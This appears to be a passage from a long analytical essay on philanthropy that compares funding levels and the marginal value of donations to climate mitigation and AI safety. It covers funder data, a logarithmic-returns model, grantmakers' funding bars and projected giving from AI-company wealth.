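Coefficient Giving has an interest in the answer because it invites donors who give at least $250,000 a year to use its advice, and their gifts extend its influence even when it doesn't control the money. It also chooses both the grants it recommends and those it compares them with. But it points donors to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise donors independently, and it admits its own mistakes. The claim's direction is believable, but the range is best treated as an informed opinion.

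The estimate also dates from October 2025. Coefficient Giving's AI budget has grown enormously since then, so it may now be funding grants further down its list, which would raise the multiplier. But new funders may have taken the best grants it left open, which would lower the multiplier.

A donor who simply follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations adds an independent source of money but little independent judgement. The money is enough for a policy group that needs a second backer, but it does much less to correct Coefficient Giving's oversights. Finding those takes knowledge of a country, a political movement or a technical subject that its staff don't have.

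A new project may also need a founder. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that many desirable projects don't exist because nobody promising has applied to run them. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and better security software for AI companies. An independent donor who knows the right person to run such a project could do more by supporting them than by adding money to a grant that Coefficient Giving already plans to make.

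A gift of $1 million would change the whole field's effective number of funders by less than 0.01, so its benefit has to come from its effect on a particular organisation. If a group gets all of its $2 million budget from Coefficient Giving, its effective number of funders is 1. Another $1 million from an independent donor would raise that to 1.8. FAR.AI had several funders in 2025, but its effective number was only about 1.1 because Coefficient Giving's three-year grant made up so much of the total.

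Before giving, the donor can ask whether Coefficient Giving considered the organisation and, if so, why it declined or limited its grant. If the work was outside Good Ventures' scope, or the organisation wanted another backer, an independent gift could be unusually valuable. If Coefficient Giving's staff doubted that the project would work, the donor needs better evidence than they had. The donor should also tell the organisation how long the support will last, since a group that hires people with a one-year gift may need Coefficient Giving to pay them the next year.

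## Comparing parts of each cause instead of the whole

The donor's $1 million would fund specific work within climate or AI safety, such as a campaign on cement rules or a study of how AI agents behave in groups. Total funding for the cause is a poor guide to how much money that work already gets.

Whether climate or AI safety looks better funded can depend on which part of climate is compared with AI safety. Foundations gave about four times as much to climate mitigation in 2024 as AI safety funders are expected to pay out in 2026. But clean electricity, the best-funded climate sector, got $840 million in 2024, a little over half of the expected AI safety total, and work on industrial emissions got about $130 million in 2023, roughly a twelfth of that total. Someone could therefore use the climate total to argue that AI safety is neglected, or the industry figure to argue that climate is.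 Neither comparison is fair, because AI safety also has thinly funded parts.

### Climate giving by sector

Esmaeili and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of the $16.4 billion that foundations gave from 2019 to 2023. Clean electricity received $1.83 billion, industry about $390 million, and super pollutants between $420 million and $440 million. Super pollutants are methane, soot, ground-level ozone and hydrofluorocarbons (gases common in refrigerators and air conditioners).

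The table shows yearly averages beside each part's share of the problem. The share for energy is a World Resources Institute figure cited in the year in review of the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF). Forests and farming account for less than the remaining 24% of emissions, which also includes emissions from waste and from chemical processes in factories.

| Part of climate work | Foundation giving per year, 2019–2023 | Share of the problem | Giving per percentage point |
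|---|---|---|---|
| All energy work, including industry | about $870 million | 76% of emissions | $11.5 million |
| Industry alone | $78 million | over a third of emissions | at most $2.3 million |
| Forests, food and farming | $460–540 million | at most 24% of emissions | at least $19 million |
| Super pollutants | $84–88 million | about half of warming | $1.7–1.8 million |

Per ton of emissions, forests and farming received at least eight times as much funding as industry. The real gap is probably smaller, because the rows overlap. Factories buy electricity, so a grant that cleans up a power grid also cuts industrial emissions. A grant to reduce methane from cattle may be counted under farming rather than super pollutants.

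The super pollutant row also uses a different measure, the share of warming rather than of emissions. Over 20 years, a ton of methane causes 86 times as much warming as a ton of carbon dioxide, but the multiple is lower over longer periods because methane breaks down much faster. A donor who wants to slow warming before 2050 will therefore rate work on super pollutants more highly than one who cares mostly about the temperature in 2200.

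These averages are out of date. Foundation giving for industry nearly tripled between 2019 and 2023 but stayed at 2–3% of the total. The same share of the $6 billion given in 2024 would be $120 million to $180 million. Funding for super pollutants is probably even further from its average. In December 2023 a group of philanthropies committed $450 million over three years, or $150 million a year if they pay it evenly. That pledge runs out around the end of 2026, so a methane group's budget for 2027 is more informative than its budget for last year.

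Other money doesn't fill the gap in industry. Abraham and colleagues find that industry received $29 billion of the world's $2 trillion in climate finance in 2024, while energy systems received $954 billion. Agriculture, forestry and other land use received only $21 billion. Foundations' average yearly giving therefore equals more than 2% of all finance for land use, but less than 0.1% for clean electricity. A donor who looked only at grants would think forests were well funded, even though land use receives little climate finance overall.

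### Climate giving by region

More than 70% of the foundation money for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe in 2024, up from just over 60% in the previous five years. Founders Pledge says emerging economies will produce the vast majority of future emissions, so the funding seems severely mismatched with where emissions will occur.

A budget can grow while its share of the total falls. Foundation giving for Brazil rose from $70 million in 2019 to about $95 million in 2023, but its share of the world total fell from 4% to just over 2% because giving elsewhere grew faster. Menon and Dooley report a much faster rise in grants for food and agriculture in Africa, from $30 million in 2023 to nearly $80 million in 2024.

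Funding for work in Africa is also different from funding for African organisations. Work in the United States and Europe accounted for about 45% of tracked foundation funding from 2019 to 2023, but organisations based there received at least 75%. Some of the money for poorer countries evidently goes to American or European groups, so a local organisation can be short of funds even when donors are very interested in its country.

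Investment follows a different pattern. Emerging and developing economies received $1.2 trillion in climate finance in 2024, more than half of the world total, but China received $737 billion of that $1.2 trillion. The least developed countries received $36 billion, 21% less than in 2023. The claim that poorer countries are neglected is therefore much stronger for a least developed country such as Malawi than for China.

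### Choosing the size of the part

A donor who keeps dividing a cause into smaller parts will always find one that looks neglected. Esmaeili and colleagues divide their data into 15 kinds of work and ten regions, counting global work as a region. Of the 150 combinations, 26 received an average of less than $1 million a year. Work on super pollutants in Africa received an average of $100,000 a year, so the donor's gift would increase its funding elevenfold for one year.

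Much of that apparent shortage may come from how grants are labeled. Another $65 million a year went to global super pollutant work, and a project on leaks from African oil fields could easily be in that category. The data also show no money for challenging fossil fuels in India, although clean electricity there received $45 million a year. A funder could reasonably put a grant for replacing coal plants under either heading.

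Counting only money that could do the same job also determines how broadly to define the part. For a campaign to stop methane leaks in Nigeria, the relevant funding is grants for Nigeria plus the global methane programmes that could work there. It helps to set these boundaries before looking at funding data, because searching 150 combinations for the smallest figure will always turn up a small one.

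The two parts should also be similar in breadth. Industry is one of about a dozen climate sectors, so technical AI safety is a better match for it than all of AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, slightly more than foundations worldwide gave to climate work on industry in 2023, so climate no longer has more funding in this comparison.

### Thinly funded parts of AI safety

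To estimate the funding for one part of AI safety, a donor has to work from Manifund's descriptions of what individual funders cover. These usually give a limit on the funding rather than a total.

Astralis is the funder most focused on Asia, including China. It gave more than $30 million to over 15 grantees in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year, but it also funds work in Europe. If half went to Asia, the region received about $10 million a year, or about 2% of what all AI safety funders gave in 2025. If Astralis meets its 2026 target, funding for Asia may be growing as fast as the rest of the field.

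Verification means checking whether countries or companies are keeping an agreement about AI, for example by inspecting data centres. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme, lists international agreements and verification as one of six areas that will share €50 million over three to seven years. An equal split would give this area €1.2 million to €2.8 million a year. SFF has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, with help from other companies' experts and oversight by an independent supervisor. Most of a prize arrives only after the work is done, though SFF will consider grants for people preparing an inspection.

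Corrigibility research, a still narrower part of AI safety, tries to design AI systems that accept correction and let people shut them down. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and has paid another $75,000 in prizes. The many unfunded applications could mean that good projects still need money, or that most of the proposals were weak. Larger grants for AI alignment and control also pay for closely related work, so the fund's small budget understates how much money the subject receives.

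Researchers who work on digital minds study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests of their own, and how people should treat them if so. Macroscopic includes AI welfare among the subjects it funds, and Longview has a private fund for digital minds, but neither publishes its total funding for this work. The work mostly concerns harm to AI systems rather than harm from them, which makes it a separate cause from AI safety, though a related one. A donor who finds it neglected shouldn't count that as evidence that AI safety needs money.

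The next table compares some of these figures with funding for two narrow parts of climate, shipping and solar geoengineering. The shipping figure comes from Beasley, who reports that foundation giving had more than tripled since 2018. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. SRM360's *Who funds work on solar geoengineering* (2026) counts $214 million in funding for it from 2021 to 2025, 11 times the total for 2011 to 2015.

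| Part | Known money | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions from shipping | $16 million in 2022 | Foundations |
| Solar geoengineering | about $43 million a year, 2021–2025 | Foundations, governments and investors |
| AI safety in Asia | at most about $20 million a year | Astralis in its first 18 months, including Europe |
| Verifying AI agreements | €1.2–2.8 million a year | GTR, if it splits its money equally |
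| Safety of AI agents that interact | up to $10 million | One call for research by five funders, including Google DeepMind |
| Corrigibility | about $0.2 million so far in 2026 | One fund |

The table understates funding for most of the AI parts because it leaves out other funders. Even so, narrow parts of both causes receive millions or tens of millions of dollars. The fourfold funding gap between the causes doesn't help a donor choose between, say, shipping rules and research on interacting AI agents.

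A small field can also have one well-funded part. According to SRM360, the University of Chicago's programme on climate interventions reported $2.5 million in 2025, and the Degrees Initiative has spent or committed a total of $8.2 million for solar geoengineering researchers in 27 developing countries. But SRM360's *SRM Funding* (2026) reports that investors in one company, Stardust Solutions, have spent and committed more than any other source in the field. Their money develops a commercial product and does little for a scientist in Ghana who wants to model how solar geoengineering would affect local rainfall.

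### Why a part may be small

Some parts of a cause receive little money because donors avoid good work for poor reasons. In *Robust to Risk*, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that fashion, donors' identities and the habits of established organisations shape where philanthropic money goes. They estimate that left-leaning climate groups in the United States received at least ten times as much as right-of-centre ones. Founders Pledge, which published the report, funds some of the right-of-centre groups, and there may be fewer such groups to fund. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to justify when climate laws need support from both parties to last.

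Part of a cause may get little funding because the work is hard to do. From 2019 to 2023, foundations gave an average of about $10,000 a year for cutting industrial emissions in Latin America outside Brazil. Steel and cement plants there emit plenty of carbon dioxide, so lack of need doesn't explain the small sum. Menon and Dooley list several obstacles to funding climate work in Latin America, Africa and Asia, including a shortage of organisations ready to receive grants, the cost of complying with rules in two countries, and doubts about how much money local groups can absorb. Industrial work is also difficult to fund because climate investment grows fastest where projects have clear revenue, and cleaner cement often costs more than ordinary cement. The donor should check whether a capable organisation could spend $1 million well within a year or two, and which government or company decision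 that organisation expects to change. If no such organisation exists, the donor might achieve more by paying a regional climate foundation to build one.

Solar geoengineering is one part of climate philanthropy that many people oppose. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) sets out the critics' objections: it doesn't address the causes of climate change, its effects are largely unknown, and it would give considerable power to anyone who controlled it. Critics also argue that outdoor experiments short of full deployment can't settle the main questions but could build political support for deployment. According to Chalmin's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (2026), the Geoengineering Monitor tracks projects for campaign groups that want to stop them.

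Opposition can leave useful research without money, but these objections concern harm that the research itself might cause, so a donor can't dismiss them as prejudice. The donor should ask whether the objection would still apply if the project succeeded. It would apply strongly to a company's plan to sell the technology, and much less to a study of who should be allowed to veto its use. The field is also growing rapidly, so a donor should be cautious about relying on old figures. Funding was a little under $6 million in 2020, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Research reveals increase in solar geoengineering funding in last five years* (2026), and had reached more than $60 million by September 2025.

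Governments may already be paying for the work a donor is considering. Foundations gave $45 million for industrial decarbonisation in the United States in 2023, and in March 2024 the federal government announced $6 billion for the same purpose, more than 130 times as much. Foundations then had good reason to leave factory upgrades to the government. But Ackva and colleagues report that the Trump administration later cancelled energy projects on a large scale and withdrew money that Congress had already approved. Public support for climate work in developing countries is also shrinking. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) finds that new pledges dropped by more than 70% in 2026. The donor should therefore check whether public money is still reaching projects. If it has stopped, a grant could rescue a project or, at much lower cost, support people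 trying to get the money restored.

Private investors can fill a gap just as suddenly. Advanced geothermal energy, which takes heat from deep rock, and new nuclear reactors have both attracted stock market investors who want to power AI data centres. The Los Angeles Times' *AI power boom sparks record rush into climate tech deals* (2026) reports that climate technology companies raised $6.7 billion from new listings in the first half of 2026. About 65% of that, or roughly $4.4 billion, went to the geothermal developer Fervo, the reactor company X-Energy and a maker of power equipment. A $1 million gift towards a geothermal plant would be trivial by comparison. Work on drilling permits or reactor licensing is a different part of the cause, and investors may not pay for it, especially if their competitors would benefit too. The donor also needs to know how secure the private money is, since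 by July Fervo's shares had fallen about 35% from their peak and X-Energy's about 55%.

Inspections between AI companies are a small field because they are new. SFF is offering its prize for starting them, so there are no past results to compare with other work. The donor should check whether any company has agreed to admit inspectors, who has the technical skill to inspect, and what those people would do without the grant. The donor could also ask other funders about their plans for the next year. A gift that pays the first two salaries could decide whether the work starts, but a year later it might be one of several offers.

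## Turning a funding ratio into a ratio of marginal value

A funding ratio compares how much money each cause has, but the donor wants to know how much good the next $1 million would do. Climate gets eight times as much money as AI safety. Concluding that a dollar for AI safety does eight times as much good requires one assumption about how quickly returns diminish and another about how the causes would compare if they had equal funding. People who argue from neglectedness often draw this conclusion but rarely state the assumptions.

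### Deriving the ratio

Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of funding adds the same benefit. If *x* is a cause's funding, the total good it does is

benefit = *k* · ln(*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is a number that differs between causes. Marginal value is the slope of this curve, or the extra benefit per extra dollar. The slope of ln(*x*) is 1/*x*, so

marginal value = *k* / *x*

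Dividing AI safety's marginal value by climate's gives AI safety's advantage:

advantage = (*k* of AI safety ÷ *k* of climate) × (climate funding ÷ AI safety funding)

The second bracket is the funding ratio. Anyone who leaves out the first bracket is assuming that it equals 1.

If climate giving is $15 billion, near the middle of ClimateWorks' range, and AI safety giving is $0.57 billion, the 2025 total, a $1 million gift increases climate giving by 0.0067% or AI safety giving by 0.175%. With equal *k*, the gift does about 26 times as much good in AI safety. At the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026, the same gift increases AI safety giving by only 0.054%, and the advantage falls to about 8 times, even if neither problem has become more or less serious.

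### What *k* contains

Under logarithmic returns, 1% more funding adds about *k*/100 units of good. In 80,000 Hours' terms, *k* is scale multiplied by tractability, and 1/*x* is neglectedness. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a similar formula from a model of research problems, which gives "tractability" a mathematical meaning.

For climate, *k* depends on how much harm warming will do and how much of that harm a given percentage increase in giving prevents. For AI safety, it depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much the work reduces that chance. Both also depend on the donor's values, such as how much weight to give people not yet born.

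Equal *k* means that if both causes had the same budget, a dollar would do as much good in either. A donor who doubts this can instead compare the good that doubling each cause's funding would do. At the 2025 totals, AI safety is the better choice if doubling its funding would do more than 1/26 as much good as doubling climate's. At the 2026 totals, the threshold is about 1/8.

The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* suggests a limit on how much tractability can change *k*. In its opening dialogue, Amy thinks one cause is 300 times larger in scale than another, and Bernard replies that it might be 100 times less tractable. The essay argues that Bernard must then believe either that the smaller cause is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger cause. A donor who thinks nobody knows how to make advanced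 AI safe holds the last view and has a good reason to give AI safety a much lower *k*.

Estimates of *k* are rough even for charities with similar aims. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how it and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, each assessed a sample of the other's grants. Their estimates differed by an average factor of about 1.1 for GiveWell's grants and about 3 for Coefficient Giving's, many of which funded riskier work on policy and research. A roughly threefold error in *k* would change the donor's answer almost as much as a year's growth in AI safety giving.

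### How quickly returns diminish

Returns don't have to be logarithmic. A more general form is

marginal value = *k* · *x*^(−η)

where η (eta) is an elasticity: when funding grows by 1%, marginal value falls by about η percent. If η is 0, returns don't diminish at all, as with the haulier who clears rubbish from a garden. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic. Doubling a cause's funding divides its marginal value by 1.4 when η is 0.5, by 2 when η is 1, and by 2.8 when η is 1.5.

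If both causes have the same η, AI safety's advantage is the ratio of the two *k*s multiplied by the funding ratio raised to the power of η. The table shows the result for equal *k* and $15 billion of climate giving.

| η | AI safety at $0.57 billion | AI safety at $1.85 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 26 | 8.1 |
| 1.5 | 135 | 23 |

The advantage for 2026 could therefore be about 3 or about 23 with no disagreement about funding at all.

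### Adding other spending

So far *x* has included only giving, but it should also include other money that funds the same work. The next table keeps *k* equal and η at 1, and adds invented amounts of such money, $2 billion a year for AI safety and $15 billion for climate. The last row uses the $2,008 billion of climate finance from all sources in 2024.

| Money counted | Advantage in 2025 | Advantage in 2026 |
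|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 26 | 8.1 |
| Plus $2 billion for AI safety | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Plus $15 billion for climate | 53 | 16 |
| Plus both | 12 | 7.8 |
| All climate finance, but only giving for AI safety | 3,500 | 1,100 |

An extra $2 billion from companies and governments would roughly halve AI safety's advantage for 2026. Growth in giving would also matter less because donors would supply a smaller part of the total, so the advantage would fall by a third between 2025 and 2026 instead of by more than two thirds.

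The last row is a mistake because each *k* belongs to a particular definition of *x*, so a donor who counts more money in *x* has to estimate *k* again. Doubling climate giving would take another $15 billion, while doubling climate finance would take another $2 trillion and surely do far more good. If climate's *k* rises by the same factor as its *x*, about 134, the advantage stays at 8. If the donor keeps the old *k*, the advantage rises to 1,100, or to about 36,000 with an η of 1.5.

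### The case for logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many separate problems. He assumes that the costs of solving them are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that solving an expensive problem is not generally worth more than solving a cheap one, and that no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and that solving any of them does the same amount of good. The first ten cost $10 million altogether, the next ten $100 million, and the last ten $1 billion. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before and adds the same benefit, so returns are approximately logarithmic.

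Real funders don't know all the costs and benefits in advance, so Cotton-Barratt tried three ways of choosing what to work on. Returns are roughly logarithmic if people start with either the best value for money or the easiest problems. They diminish more slowly if people work on everything at once with equal resources. In one of his models, with 100 problems that each cost 5% more than the last, doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced marginal value by a factor of 1.4 (an η of about 0.5). With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9 (an η of about 0.9). He doubts that the slower decline is common in practice, because it happens in the model when the problems run out, and a growing field usually finds new questions.

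Some evidence from science and industry fits this theory. In 1978 Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries come at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt finds the same pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, though he notes that it may have other causes. Both examples measure the number of discoveries or products, not how much good they do.

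A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt cites, suggests that young fields are different. Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors has a logarithmic relationship to the total number of contributors in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. The square-root relationship corresponds to an η of 0.5. Cotton-Barratt warns that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

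If the finding did carry over, AI safety would have an η of 0.5 and climate an η of 1. The two *k* values would then be in different units, so the donor would have to assume an advantage in one year and work forward. If the advantage were 26 in 2025, growth in AI safety giving to $1.85 billion would reduce it to about 15, not 8.

### Evidence from funding bars

A grantmaker's funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness it will accept, is its own estimate of marginal value. If the bar falls as spending grows, the implied η is the logarithm of the factor by which the bar falls divided by the logarithm of the factor by which spending grows. Coefficient Giving does not state a bar in its account of its growing AI safety budget, so the best evidence comes from global health, where budgets grew very quickly in 2026.

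In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its announcement, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), also halves the bar for global health and wellbeing grants, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which for health work means saving a year of healthy life for $100. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's grants for people and farm animals came to more than $400 million, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

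GiveWell had already lowered its own bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and about $1 billion expected for 2026.

In one earlier example, Open Philanthropy cut its bar for GiveWell's recommendations by about 20% in the year it tripled their funding (Berger 2021, *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*). In another, Good Ventures' assets grew by about 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, but Coefficient Giving lowered its bar only from 2,100x to 2,000x.

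| Change | Money | Bar | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's funding for GiveWell's recommendations, 2020–2021 | $100 million to $300 million | down about 20% | 0.2 |
| Good Ventures' assets, 2023–2025 | up about 50% | 2,100x to 2,000x | 0.1 |
| GiveWell's grants, 2025–2026 | $418 million to about $1 billion | 8x to 6x | 0.3 |
| Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing grants, 2025–2026 | about $400 million to $1.0–1.3 billion | 2,000x to 1,000x | 0.6–0.8 |

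The low end of the last row assumes that Coefficient Giving's grants outside GiveWell's recommendations stay near $300 million.

All four values are below 1, but the range of available projects was growing at the same time. GiveWell's research team went from 38 people to 79 in two years, so it could find more good programmes at any given bar. GiveWell attributes only about $90 million of its 2026 grants to the lower bar. If it would have granted $910 million at 8x and will grant $1 billion at 6x, the implied η is about 3. The same change in the bar therefore gives an η of 0.3 if the grants found through extra searching are included and about 3 if they are excluded. GiveWell (2026) also notes that it used a different benchmark before November 2025, when it set the 8x bar, so the comparison between years is loose.

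Searching for better opportunities also kept Coefficient Giving's bar high until 2026. In 2021, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that it might have to raise its bar again if it found enough good research and advocacy to fund. Its bar rose from 1,100x to 1,200x in 2022 to about 2,100x a year later, partly because it had found better opportunities. In December 2025 it gave the same reason for lowering the bar so little, pointing to new funds for lead exposure and economic growth.

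The last row of the table is the most informative. Coefficient Giving lowered its bar mainly because it expects more money for global health in the coming years, so the change came more from the supply of money than of projects. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that this money may never arrive. That possibility affects whether the decision was wise, but not how much the bar had to fall. The true η may be somewhat higher than 0.8 because GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026 from all its donors, so part of Coefficient Giving's commitment may go out later.

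Climate advocacy and AI safety research probably have a higher η than the health programmes GiveWell recommends. In 2022, Open Philanthropy illustrated the difference using two imaginary charities with invented figures. One distributes bednets, and its cost-effectiveness falls only from 1,100x for the first $10 million to 1,000x for the next, because it can do similar work in a new area. The other researches malaria treatments, and its cost-effectiveness falls from 2,000x to 500x, because there may not be enough specialists to hire. If each figure is the value of a dollar midway through its $10 million, η is about 0.1 for bednets and 1.3 for research. Most of what donors fund in climate and AI safety is closer to the research charity.

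The speed of growth matters too. Open Philanthropy expected that quadrupling its spending in one year would require a much lower bar than quadrupling it over a decade. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, and it names staff time as its main constraint. So η for AI safety could be well above 1 in the short run, and the value of the next dollar may have fallen by a larger factor than funding has grown. That value could recover as organisations hire and new ones open.

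None of this measures η for either cause, but a range of 0.5 to 1.5, with 1 as the default, fits the theory and most of the evidence. For 2026, that range makes marginal funding for AI safety between 3 and 23 times as valuable as marginal funding for climate, if *k* is equal for both.

### Where the formula fails

**Increasing returns.** In a young field, more money can raise the value of the next dollar. A new laboratory needs a director, several researchers and enough computing power before it produces much, so the first $500,000 may achieve little and the next $500,000 a lot. Increasing returns favour climate, where more organisations are already running, if the donor would be the only backer of a new AI safety project. If other donors are ready to fund the rest of the project, they favour AI safety, because each gift makes the others more useful.

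**Policy wins.** A law either passes or fails. Suppose a campaign needs $5 million to succeed and has raised $4.5 million. The next $500,000 is worth as much as the whole law, and any money after that is worth almost nothing. When nobody knows how much a campaign needs, the expected benefit rises more smoothly with funding, and Cotton-Barratt finds that it is often roughly logarithmic again. The formula is therefore a fair guide for a donor who knows nothing about the campaign, but a poor one for a donor who knows how the legislators plan to vote. This slightly favours climate, since its campaigners have more past laws to help them judge how close they are to success.

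The worked examples use one year's giving, but Cotton-Barratt's *x* is all the money ever spent on a field. Foundations gave about $22 billion for climate mitigation from 2019 to 2024, while AI safety giving from 2024 to 2026 will total roughly $2.7 billion if the 2026 forecasts hold. The ratio is about 8 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 between climate foundations' giving in 2024 and AI safety commitments in 2026. Counting past money therefore favours AI safety, even though both totals leave out earlier years. Research on older AI models may also have gone out of date, which leaves more to do. But research funded today may go out of date just as fast, which would lower *k*.

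The formula doesn't account for opportunities that expire. A researcher who doesn't get a grant takes another job, and a bill dies when the legislative session ends. Coefficient Giving argues that money for AI safety is worth more now than in two years, because organisations need time to grow and transformative AI may arrive soon. If so, deadlines are a reason to give this year's money to AI safety. Climate donors face deadlines too, because a new coal plant can run for decades, but they will probably still have useful work to fund in 2035. Expiry also weakens the case for counting past spending, because many of the AI safety projects that nobody funded in 2020 are no longer available. Years of neglect have therefore left fewer openings than the 8 to 1 ratio implies.

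**Funders don't always pick the best projects first.** The better funders are at choosing, the sooner the best projects are funded. Climate funders seem to have missed some good ones, judging by the small share of American climate money that goes to right-of-centre groups. This favours climate, because a well-informed donor can find better projects there than the size of the field would suggest. AI safety has gaps too, such as the policy groups that Good Ventures won't fund. If funders chose no better than chance and had plenty of projects left, η would be close to zero, and the funding ratio would not help the donor decide where to give.

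## Whether AI wealth will close the gap

The ratios so far cover money that funders have given or expect to give by the end of 2026. Far larger sums may follow, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars that they say will go to good causes. If enough of this money went to AI safety, the field would be as well funded as climate, and the argument from neglectedness would fail.

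### The $370 billion projection

Most estimates of this money go back to Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, published the essay in May and calls her calculation napkin math. It has four steps:

1. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake was worth about $220 billion.
2. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which puts the pledge at about $90 billion.
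3. Anthropic's employees have shares in donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity: the donor gets a tax deduction when the shares go in and chooses the recipients later. An outside estimate put them at $20–40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, and Ransohoff raised this to $60 billion.
4. Together the three pools come to $370 billion. Spending 10% of that each year would mean $37 billion in new giving.

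Foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%, so Ransohoff considers 10% conservative. Her high case, about $100 billion a year, assumes that both companies double in value and the donors spend 15%. She calls all these sums targets because the donors will spend the money only if they find projects they like.

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public debate from July, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving accepted the figures as rough orders of magnitude but thought outcomes could vary much more than a single number suggests. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, doubted the payout rate because wealthy people have tended to give away only 1–1.5% a year, even during campaigns urging them to give more. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) also wouldn't rely too heavily on the projection, given the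 record of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their fortunes.

Reich's rate is a fair test for the founders, who still own their shares and can change their minds. It fits the other two pools less well, because the OpenAI Foundation has to use its assets for its charitable purposes and employees can't take back shares they have given to a donor-advised fund.

Money in those two pools can still sit idle for years. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and Reich points out that the firms running them earn fees on whatever stays in the account. Berger replied that the funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Money can still sit idle at that average rate, because some accounts empty quickly while others pay out nothing.

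So far, the OpenAI Foundation is spending far less than the $22 billion a year that the projection assumes. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and $1 billion is less than 0.5% of its $220 billion. Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation, which would normally have to pay out 5% a year, or $11 billion at the May valuation.

### Listings and pledges since May

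Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at $97.17, which valued it at nearly $1.8 trillion (Mint, *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*). Counting only the shares outstanding, the closing value was $1.3 trillion (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). The $1.8 trillion figure also includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

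The founders own about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged 80% of them. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price and $131 billion at the close. The Korea Times reports $150 billion as the value of all the founders' shares, while World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports it as the value of the pledged 80%, which fits the opening price.

Anthropic's listing documents describe the pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal. The founders haven't fixed when they will give or to whom, and a transfer to a donor-advised fund would count toward the pledge. But they have little reason to keep shares for control. A company they own jointly has 50.1% of shareholder votes, and a founder can keep a say in how it votes after giving away 98% of their shares.

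KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, though at least one founder planned to donate within weeks of the listing.

OpenAI has not gone public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that its chief executive called September an "ill-advised moment to go public". By December, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. It had also lowered the valuation it sought in private fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

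The next table updates the projection using Anthropic's offer price and OpenAI's target valuation. The employees' figure grows in line with Anthropic's value.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $325 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| **Total** | **$370 billion** | **$537 billion** |
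| **10% a year** | **$37 billion** | **$54 billion** |

The OpenAI row is the least certain because investors haven't yet agreed to the target. If the foundation's stake is still worth $220 billion, the November total falls to $432 billion.

Figures Anthropic announced in October allow a rough check of the table's $100 billion estimate for employees. The company committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund and said that about 20% of its shares would now go to the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. About half of its employees take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge. If the 20% includes both the fund's 5% and the founders' pledge of about 8%, roughly 7% is left for employees and the matching shares. That would be worth about $105 billion at the offer price, close to the table's estimate.

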